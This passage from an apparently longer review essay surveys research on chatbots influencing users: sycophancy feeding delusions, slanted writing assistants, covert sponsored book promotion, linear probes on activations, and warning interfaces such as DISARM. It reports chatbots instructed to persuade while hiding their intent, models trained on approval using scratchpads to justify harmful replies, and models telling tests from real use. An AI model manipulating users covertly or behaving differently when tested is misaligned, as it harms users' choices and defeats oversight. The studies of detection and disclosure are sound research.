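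In the logs, chatbots agree with users' delusions, but this does not establish that the agreement caused the delusions. All 19 people had reported harm, so there is no comparison with unharmed users, and training makes sycophancy common in ordinary conversations too. Moore concludes only that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm, about half from users and half from people who knew them. Delusions appeared in 55% of the accounts, and chatbots had validated the person's beliefs in 32%. Only 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis. The accounts don't establish that chatbots make healthy people delusional, because nearly a third involved someone with a history of mental illness, and early symptoms often go undiagnosed. They also can't show how common the problem is, because people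 volunteered them.

The most common delusion was that the AI was conscious. A companion that begs its user not to leave could plausibly encourage this belief. But 68% of the accounts involved ChatGPT, a general assistant, so they are weaker evidence about companion apps than about long, personal conversations with chatbots of any kind.

Such conversations may escalate because the chatbot agrees when a user mentions a suspicion, and the user returns with more confidence. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models this feedback and suggests that a chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies can make it worse, because the chatbot keeps building on its own mistakes. *AI Psychosis* (2026) used simulated users based on the posting histories of real Reddit users. Delusion-related language increased during the conversation when those histories already contained it. The study shows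 only how the text changed, since simulated users can't become ill.

A chatbot may be able to mislead users without exploiting a psychological weakness. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a sycophantic chatbot could mislead even a user who weighs evidence perfectly. Real users may be more vulnerable, particularly if they are isolated or unwell.

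Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that the same sympathetic sentence can console one person, trap another and strengthen a third person's delusion, so the harm arises over the course of the relationship. Reading individual replies therefore won't identify who is at risk. They also warn that removing warmth from every reply would take support away from isolated people who benefit from it.

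A company could test part of this by randomly giving some users a version of the same companion that doesn't try to stop them from leaving, then comparing their loneliness, friendships and attempts to quit with other users' over several months. Meta has already compared versions of its chatbot on live users, but it measured heart reactions and helpfulness rather than these outcomes.

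## Why users and developers often cannot see what caused the change

Randomly varying a companion app's farewells would show their average effect on users, but not why any particular user stayed. Asking users is unreliable because people are often wrong about why they did something, especially when they had no reason to notice the cause. Developers have records that users lack, but those records also leave out much of the mechanism.

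### What people know about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the classic case against trusting people's explanations of their own behaviour. They argued that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an onlooker would, rather than by remembering how they made it. Their explanations tend to be accurate only when the real cause was conspicuous and plausible.

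In a well-known experiment, passers-by judged stockings laid out in a row. They heavily favoured the item on the far right, although the researchers had randomised the order. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly.

People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had a free choice moved towards the position they had argued for. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one. So a user who tells a researcher "I've always thought that" after talking to a chatbot may sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

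In studies of "choice blindness", people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph. Many don't notice, and go on to explain why they preferred a face they had rejected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it was widely cited but no research programme had continued its work.

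Philosophers dispute what the stocking experiment shows. *Stranger than Fiction* considers whether an item's position made it look brighter to some people. If so, a person who said they chose the stockings for their brightness would be right about their reason and wrong only about the stockings. Someone else might hear "why did you choose these?" as a request to justify the choice, and not try to identify its cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the experiment misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal.

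*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people do understand their choices. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. For the average participant, reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films. Participants were less accurate about the shortcuts they had used to combine the attributes.

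People could report their preferences accurately without introspection, by remembering what they chose. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to guess the weights accurately. These observers did worse than the participants, which suggests that the participants had some direct knowledge of how they had decided.

These results are compatible with the stocking experiment, because Morris and colleagues displayed and labelled everything that was supposed to matter, whereas nobody told the passers-by that position might matter. A chatbot with a hidden goal often controls which attributes the user sees. A user may correctly say they bought a fitness tracker for its battery life, a reason the system supplied, without knowing that the chatbot left out two rivals with longer-lasting batteries.

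### Writing with a slanted assistant

Writing assistants are a good test of whether people notice such influence, because their suggestions don't look like arguments. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue to some participants that social media is good for society, and to the rest that it is bad.

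People with either assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in a given sentence. Their opinions also changed. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. People wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, and the assistant still influenced those who spent four to six minutes on the task, though less than it influenced those who rushed.

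Most people did not notice the assistant's slant. Among people whose views matched the slant, 10% thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, and about 34% said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Among people whose views it contradicted, the figures were 30% and about 20%.

Most of the people who denied that the assistant had changed their opinion may have been right. The share who said social media was good rose by only 10 percentage points, so most people may have given the same answer without it. Denials that it had affected what they wrote are harder to believe, because that effect was much larger.

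To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment and interviewed 19 new participants while playing back a recording of each person's writing. The assistant made its suggestions during pauses, when people would otherwise have been working out what to say. One participant complained, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." People asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought, and they agreed rather easily. A participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong".

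These writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered. Sometimes they rejected a suggestion and wrote a rebuttal to it, so the assistant had still chosen their topic. In the logs, the topics of the suggestions tended to become the topics of the posts, which fits this account. The logs also show that people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, presumably because judging suggestions takes time.

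The interviews ask people to explain themselves, so they have the weakness that Nisbett and Wilson identified. But watching their own sessions played back seems to have helped some participants recognise that the suggestions had taken them somewhere they hadn't intended to go. A record of what the system offered may therefore reveal an influence that people would miss if they relied on memory alone.

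*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, an assistant that favoured standardised testing moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its words. The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on people's memories of what they used to think. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's didn't move.

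Most participants again thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some of them about its bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). A general warning may fail here because it doesn't tell writers which of their ideas came from the assistant. Both experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade.

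People may also accept an influence after someone has pointed it out, if they like the result. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted thought the writers of those paragraphs were more opinionated, competent and privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. When the researchers trained reward models to reduce the distortions, writers accepted the resulting text less often.

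### Products recommended inside a chat

A hidden goal is most likely to be profitable in advertising. Users can learn to skip the sponsored results on a search page, but in a chat the advertisement can be part of the answer.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot for writing, planning and free conversation. For about two-thirds of them, the chatbot worked products into its answers. Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% of these people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant felt the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". Some versions had a "Sponsored" link beneath the answers. About half the people who had the link said they never noticed it, and no more than four people clicked on it.

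The chatbot advertised at nearly every opportunity, so users might find less frequent advertisements even harder to spot. The experiment measured what people thought of the products and the chatbot, but not what they chose to buy.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the choices of 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each picked one book from a catalogue of about 5,500, believing they would receive it. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books first. Others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

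The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they identified the promotion. The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a person named as promoted, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
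| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference unless the model was instructed to persuade. With those instructions, only 22.3% of people reported any bias. Those who noticed usually identified the promoted books correctly, so the main difficulty was noticing the bias at all. The warning and labels did not produce a statistically significant reduction in sponsored choices. When the models hid their intent, the promotion was harder to detect but also much less effective, because they toned down their sales technique.

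The readers don't seem to have lost much. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of their book, and people who had used a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as anyone else. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had genuinely convinced people. But they had picked the sponsored books at random from those matching the request, so a sponsored book was probably about as suitable as the alternatives, and readers had little reason to give it up. Most people in every group still preferred the dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasive chats, compared with 1 point on the search page.

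The way the models promoted sponsored books helps explain why so few people noticed. The models praised these books lavishly, but how they described the other books predicted people's choices better. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model attached caveats to the others or gave them flat, cursory descriptions. The researchers didn't control when the models did this, so they can't be sure that it caused the choices. If it did, much of the influence came from what the chatbot left out about books the reader then ignored, which is very hard to notice during the conversation.

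### What a developer can examine

A developer can read the model's replies, any reasoning it wrote before replying, and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

The replies record everything the chatbot told the user, but they don't show what it could have said instead. Salvi and colleagues found that models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They could compare the two only because they knew which books were sponsored. An auditor who doesn't know that the model is promoting a book would see five book descriptions of different lengths. The auditor also can't infer the effect on users from obvious tactics, because Shen and colleagues found that the tactics detected don't correspond to how much beliefs shift.

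Serious cases are also hard to find by reading replies on a large scale, because they are rare. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand could severely distort someone's beliefs, a higher rate than Sharma and colleagues found in their audit of Claude. Suppose also that a company's classifier catches 90% of these conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million conversations, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 real cases and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so only about 8% of the flagged conversations would be real cases.

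An audit like this also has no comparison group, so it can find a conversation in which a chatbot endorsed a conspiracy theory but can't establish whether the user would have believed the theory anyway. It will probably also miss subtle influence, such as a cursory description of a rival product, because that doesn't look like a distortion of anyone's beliefs.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows a goal that its reply hides. But in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the models trained on user approval mostly used their private scratchpads to present harmful replies as good for the user. People in the stocking experiment likewise gave plausible explanations that left out the likely cause. A model might also favour one product without writing down any plan to do so.

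Developers may see different behavior in testing from what users see. According to Bengio and colleagues, models can increasingly tell a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

Activations are harder for a model to disguise, but they are long lists of unlabeled numbers, so a developer needs a way to work out what they represent.

### Following persuasion with a linear probe

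A linear probe, one of the simplest ways to do this, is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the text the model is processing. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) used probes to follow persuasion through a conversation.

They began by having GPT-4o write conversations in which one speaker tries to persuade another, with about 100 examples of success and 100 of failure. They fed these to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and recorded its activations at one of its later layers. The model itself stayed fixed. They then trained the probe to tell the two kinds of conversation apart. With two possible outcomes, the probe's formula amounts to

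p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the persuasion succeeded. If w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5, and if it is 2, p is about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average −log(probability given to the correct label).

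The researchers applied the probe after every turn of new conversations to estimate whether the listener had been persuaded by that point. They tested it on conversations written by GPT models and on real ones in which one person asked another to donate to charity. In one real conversation, the estimate dropped sharply when the listener said they chose their own charities.

The probe worked well in some respects. On the artificial conversations, it separated successes from failures perfectly by the second-to-last turn. On the human ones, it did best around the middle. Running it takes very little compute once the activations are available, so a company could apply it to far more conversations than it could analyze with a large model.

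But these were the points at which people usually announced their decision, so the probe may mostly have detected the agreement itself rather than what produced it. It also made mistakes, such as raising its estimate again at the end of the conversation where the listener refused, when the speakers exchanged pleasantries like "Have a nice day!"

Jaipersaud and colleagues trained other probes to identify the listener's personality and the persuader's strategy (an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility). No method was consistently best at identifying personality. The strategies were hard to check because GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on them only modestly (a score of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers therefore compared the probe's answers with those of another model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The probe's answers were closer to GPT-4.1-Nano's than Llama's were when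 it was asked directly, but GPT-4.1-Nano's answers could also be wrong.

The most important limitation is that Llama only read these conversations and didn't write any of them. The probe therefore shows how an outside model represents the text, not how the persuader chose its words. The researchers expect probes to be most useful when applied to the persuading model as it runs.

Even then, a probe could show only that information is present in the network. A model may represent that a user is lonely without using this to choose a reply. To test whether it does, researchers would have to alter that part of the activations and see whether the reply changed. If removing the pattern for loneliness made the guilt appeal disappear, that would be good evidence that the user's loneliness had prompted it.

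### The person's half of the mechanism

Even if such a test showed a developer exactly why the model had written a guilt appeal, the developer wouldn't know whether the user stayed out of guilt, politeness or curiosity, or because they had nothing else to do.

In their writing experiments, Jakesch and colleagues wrote the assistant's hidden instructions and logged every suggestion and keystroke, but they still couldn't determine why people's opinions had changed. They proposed three explanations.

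The assistant's influence was there from the first sentence. If it had come from new information or good arguments, it should have grown as people read more suggestions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that people who read the assistant's arguments as a list changed their views less than those who saw them while writing.

Another possible explanation is that people treated the assistant as an authority or felt some social pressure to go along with it. Most considered it knowledgeable, even when it disagreed with them, but their comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to comply.

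The remaining explanation is that the assistant changed what people did, which then changed their opinions. Someone who has just written three criticisms of social media may infer that they dislike it, or may adjust their opinion to fit what they wrote. The criticisms may also come to mind more easily afterwards. Williams-Ceci mentions all these possibilities and says the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between them.

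If the influence works through behaviour, feeling in control may contribute to it. In the older essay experiments, people changed their minds when they believed they had written freely, but not when they were forced or paid heavily. Bhat and colleagues found that people using a slanted assistant felt entirely free. This link is speculative, but researchers could test it by requiring some participants to use the suggestions and letting others choose.

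The influence looks much more like manipulation if people inferred their opinions from sentences a machine had started for them than if they responded to good arguments.

### What outcomes can show about a group and about one person

Even without knowing the mechanism, researchers can work out how many people an influence affected. Suppose that 30% of people choose an option without the influence and 60% choose it with the influence, and that the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. Assume also that the influence pushed nobody away from the option. In a group of 100 people under the influence, 30 would have chosen the option anyway, 30 chose it because of the influence, and 40 didn't choose it. So the share of choosers whom the influence caused to choose is

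(0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5

Of the 60 people who chose the option, half did so because of the influence, but these numbers don't show which ones. Each of the 60 can truthfully say there was an even chance they would have chosen it anyway.

If the influence also put some people off, it caused more than half of the choices. At the extreme, it put off all 30 people who would have chosen the option without it, and caused all 60 of the actual choices. The experiment alone therefore shows only that the influence caused between 50% and 100% of the choices.

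In the book experiment, the same calculation gives (61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2, or about 56%, when the persuasive chatbot is compared with the one that only listed sponsored books first. Allowing for sampling error, at least 56% of the people who chose a sponsored book after talking to the persuasive chatbot did so because of the persuasion.

These figures also show that some people were influenced without noticing, which their own reports could never establish. The persuasion changed the choices of at least 34.4% of everyone in that group (61.2 − 26.8), but only 22.3% reported any bias. Even if everyone who noticed bias had changed their choice, at least 12% of the group were persuaded without noticing. The figures don't show this for the chatbot that hid its intent. It changed at least 13.9% of choices and 14.6% of people reported bias, so everyone it influenced could have noticed.

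Information about people's earlier preferences can help show whether the influence changed a particular customer's choice. Suppose that, among people who had said beforehand that they disliked an option, 5% would choose it without the influence and 45% choose it with the influence. Then at least 40 of every 45 who chose it, or 89%, did so because of the influence. This is much stronger evidence about a particular customer, although that customer could still be one of the other five. Getting it requires a record of the customer's preferences from before the conversation and a comparison group that never had the conversation.

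## Whether warnings and explanations protect users

People rarely notice hidden influence by themselves, so telling them about it seems natural. A company could tell users that they are talking to an AI, that the AI may try to influence them, which tactic it is using, or what its goal is. Regulators currently favour telling users that they are talking to an AI, which seems to protect them least of the four.

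### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the groups.

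About 95% of the readers who saw the AI label believed it. The label was also new information to many of them, since only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. However, the label described the model as an expert, which may have offset any distrust of machines, and the researchers had chosen policies on which few people hold firm views.

Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. This may not conflict with Gallegos and colleagues' findings, because someone can call an argument unconvincing and still shift their opinion towards its conclusion.

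The label adds even less in a chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. At least 98% of every group knew afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

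### Warning people about an attempt to influence them

Psychologists have studied such warnings, which they call forewarnings, since the 1960s. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled 17 experiments in which some people received a warning before encountering arguments against their views. The warning reduced persuasion by about 0.4 standard deviations, and 16 of the 17 results were in that direction. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average warned person resisted persuasion more than about 65% of unwarned people did.

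Smith and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that found average effects of 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. The meta-analysis also covers inoculation, in which people first see a weak form of an argument to help them resist the full version.

Wood and Quinn found that warning people about a persuasive argument can move them towards its conclusion before they hear it. Across 20 experiments, the shift was 0.37 standard deviations, and it was larger when people expected the argument to come from an expert. Wood and Quinn think people agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. When the researchers cancelled the argument, the shift largely disappeared.

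Warnings generally helped people resist persuasion more on subjects that mattered to them. In a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, a warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations when the subject was highly relevant to participants, but by only 0.17 when it wasn't. Wood and Quinn suggest that people respond to a warning by thinking of reasons for what they already believe. Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a book usually has no belief to defend, so these experiments may overstate how much a warning would help them.

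Warnings about personalised advertising have done worse. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,767 people across three experiments. Participants rated real political advertisements, some of which matched their level of openness, one of the Big Five personality traits. Some of the matching advertisements came with a pop-up warning that they seemed tailored to the reader.

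In the three experiments, the matching advertisements averaged 2.68, 2.74 and 2.84 on a five-point scale without the warning pop-up, and 2.66, 2.71 and 2.76 with it. Carrella and colleagues consider this difference negligible. But the advantage of matching was also small, and by their estimates the pop-up removed between about an eighth and a little over a third of it. They also suggest that some people took the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them.

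Teaching people about their own personality may work better. Carrella and colleagues cite *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, in which such teaching made participants better at spotting advertisements aimed at them. That study didn't measure whether the advertisements became less persuasive.

In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Given the standard errors, the true reduction could be anything from zero to about 12 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show that the warning was useless. When the researchers later explained which books they had promoted, people who had seen the warning and labels gave up their books about as often as people who hadn't. This suggests that many people who saw the warning and labels hadn't fully considered the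 sponsorship when they chose. Warnings about slanted writing assistants didn't help either.

### Revealing the goal

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions. These included the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others. People in this group argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier.

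In the index-fund experiment, by contrast, telling people about the bank's financial interest made no difference. The instructions may have helped more because they told people which way the chatbot would push and that it would try to hide this. Someone who knows only that a bank profits from their choice still has to work out which fund it wants them to buy and whether the chatbot's advice is biased. People choosing a fund may also have depended on the chatbot for basic facts, which would have made its advice harder to reject.

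Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment shows that people changed their minds less after the disclosure, but not that they judged the arguments better. The experiment found no evidence that the disclosure worked best on people who opposed the policy from the start, as it should have if people resisted by defending what they already believed. People may instead have discounted everything the chatbot told them, including good arguments. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, so some of the persuasion that the disclosure prevented may have been legitimate.

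Showing users the operator's instructions to the AI is practical because nobody has to detect manipulation in the conversation. But an operator could publish misleading instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Disclosure also can't reveal a tendency that came from training, because there may be no instruction to show.

### Nudges that people know about

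Disclosure doesn't weaken every kind of influence. *'Fear of the Light'?*, a 2023 working paper that pooled experiments on disclosed nudges, concluded that disclosure doesn't make nudges less effective. The result didn't depend much on the setting or the subject. However, all but two of the experiments took place in a laboratory or online, and a large share tested defaults.

*Transparency and nudging*, a review of this research, disputes on methodological grounds the usual conclusion that nudges still work when disclosed. It notes that almost all the experiments on behaviour disclosed the nudge by adding a message about it. If people don't read the message, or don't understand how the nudge works, the nudge will seem to work despite disclosure when they haven't really been informed.

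Still, disclosure may weaken the effect of a default less than that of a persuasive chatbot. Accepting a default saves effort even when people know why someone chose it. A chatbot with a hidden goal relies more on people mistaking it for an impartial adviser, and disclosure can correct that mistake. None of these studies compared the two directly. It is a separate question whether someone who goes along with a disclosed nudge has consented to it.

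### Showing tactics and goals during the conversation

The most detailed disclosure so far is DISARM, an interface that Smith and colleagues built to reveal a chatbot's tactics and goals during a conversation. They tested it on 488 Americans, who first rated eight statements from 0 to 100. Each person then chose a question to ask a chatbot, from subjects on which they had given low ratings and felt unsure. The chatbot used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a hidden harmful goal, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

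Everyone sent between seven and ten messages. Of the participants, 250 used an ordinary chat window and the other 238 used DISARM. Both groups saw the same thing for the first three exchanges. Then a notice appeared in the middle of the DISARM users' screens, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. The notice named the type of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social) and marked any earlier replies that had used a tactic.

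After a short tutorial, DISARM ran mostly in the background. A small tag under each manipulative reply named the type of pressure. Clicking the tag highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the tactic's name, its possible effect on the reader and the hidden goal it might serve. Users could also open a summary, modelled on a nutrition label, that counted the tactics and goals so far and described how a healthier assistant would have behaved.

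Smith and colleagues chose this design after interviewing 12 people who tried a prototype. The prototype showed a detailed list of tactics beside the conversation, but people found it overwhelming and rarely used it. They preferred short tags they could open for more detail.

The table shows the average results. Participants gave the ratings in the last five rows before the researchers revealed the chatbot's goal.

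| Measure | Ordinary chat | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the chatbot's goal (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Rise in confidence (0–100 scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| "The chatbot had good intentions" (1–7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| The chatbot was ethical (1–7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| The chatbot was capable (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| The advice was biased (1–7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Plans to act on some of the advice (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.2 |

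DISARM reduced the belief shift by 78%, or 12 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 16). The effect was large and didn't differ significantly between subjects. Some of the shift in both groups may have had nothing to do with the chatbot, because people discussed statements they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate the same statements again. That wouldn't explain the gap between the groups, but without a neutral chatbot for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 3.3-point shift that remained with DISARM was due to manipulation. Some DISARM users may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and reported a smaller change.

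People who resisted the chatbot grew more confident in their beliefs by about the same amount as people who moved towards its goal, so a user's confidence is a poor sign of whether a conversation has manipulated them.

DISARM users also trusted the chatbot less, especially its ethics and intentions. Their plans to act on the advice fell by less and still averaged 3.2 out of 7. Some people evidently recognised that the advice was biased but still meant to follow part of it.

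### How people responded once they knew

Smith and colleagues also classified all 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent. Users showed no resistance in about 40% of the messages. They disputed what the chatbot had told them in another 28%, and tried to redirect it in 24%, for instance by asking for specific suggestions or another point of view. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5%, and told it to stop manipulating them in only eight messages, such as "I need objective advice, not flattery".

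The 40% figure probably makes people look more passive than they were, because it seems to include messages sent before the notice appeared, which would be about three of the eight in an average conversation. The researchers also didn't classify the other group's messages, so it isn't known whether DISARM made people resist more openly.

People who sent a larger share of unresisting messages tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal, with a correlation of 0.28. Those who challenged its motives more often didn't reliably move less. These correlations don't show which replies protect people, because someone who is hard to persuade will probably argue more anyway. But DISARM users' beliefs moved only slightly on average, even though few people confronted the chatbot, so users may be able to resist privately while staying polite.

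### An interface that knew the manipulator's plan

The main limitation of the DISARM experiment is that the interface relied on the chatbot's own plans. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and goal to use, if any, and DISARM displayed that plan, so it didn't have to detect anything itself. An operator who wanted to manipulate users would be unlikely to provide the plan.

Smith and colleagues had tried to detect tactics and goals from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and they had a language model label them too. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

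κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The two researchers agreed with each other moderately at best, with kappas from 0.352 to 0.486. The model's agreement with them was barely better than chance, with kappas from 0.010 to 0.106. If two raters would agree on half the replies by chance, for example, these kappas would mean that the researchers agreed with each other on about 68% to 74% of the replies, and the model agreed with them on about 51% to 55%.

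Recognising manipulation seems to be harder than labelling conversations in general. When three researchers classified how users had responded, they reached 0.82 on a similar measure, although they had first refined their definitions together. An interface that relied on the model's labels would miss many manipulative replies and put warnings on non-manipulative ones.

DISARM might work even with poor labels. The experiment tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so most of the benefit may have come from the initial notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. None of the 12 people interviewed rejected a tag outright, but people may accept any plausible label. Researchers could test this by giving some users only the notice and others deliberately wrong tags. If wrong tags worked as well as correct ones, the interface would be making people suspicious without helping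 them recognise manipulation.

### Side effects of warnings

Trust in AI assistants generally fell in both groups between the start of the DISARM experiment and the end, when everyone had learned what the chatbot was doing. On three of four measures, it fell about as much without DISARM as with it. The exception was the belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind, which fell from 4.61 to 4.18 out of 7 among DISARM users but hardly changed in the other group. So most of the distrust seems to have come from using a chatbot and learning that it was manipulative, not from the interface.

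That distrust would be a problem if it led people to reject good advice. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how a false alarm affects someone using an honest chatbot.

Openness can also hurt honest operators. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might therefore lose influence and goodwill, while a campaign that hid its goal would keep both. This gives operators a reason not to disclose their goals unless everyone has to.

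Warnings may also lose their effect as people get used to them. Both experiments measured a single conversation, so they don't show whether the effect would last over many. DISARM interrupts users only once, partly because the people interviewed thought repeated warnings would be a burden. But users could still stop reading a tag that appears under reply after reply.

Some disclosures can increase compliance. Smith and colleagues cite research by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain in which people felt more pressure to follow advice after learning that the adviser was biased, even though they trusted the advice less. This could matter for companion apps, whose users may not want to seem suspicious of a companion they are fond of.

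Smith and colleagues also worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. They couldn't test this, because participants had to send at least seven messages. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required only two, and people who had seen the chatbot's instructions sent an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 for people who had seen no disclosure. Those who saw the instructions may have stayed to argue, and they were still less persuaded. But if a company earns more when users engage more, a warning that keeps them arguing could increase its income.

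Smith and colleagues therefore suggest pairing warnings with an easy way to leave or to switch to a chatbot without the hidden goal. They also want chatbots to drop the goal when a user objects, so that people don't have to keep defending themselves. The operator would have to cooperate with this, but may be the one who set the goal.

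## Whether hidden influence takes away a person's autonomy

Many users will never learn that a chatbot had a hidden goal, because its operator has little reason to tell them. Some will be no worse off, because they would have made the same choice anyway or the choice suits them. Susser and colleagues think hidden influence harms even these people by undermining their autonomy. Whether they are right depends partly on what manipulation is and partly on how much people must know about their own motives to govern their own lives.

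### Four accounts and three test cases

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On their account, manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and manipulation is more worrying when it is tailored to an individual's weakness, but influence only has to be hidden to count as manipulation.

Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation can happen in the open and is defined by carelessness. On his account, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons that person has for it.

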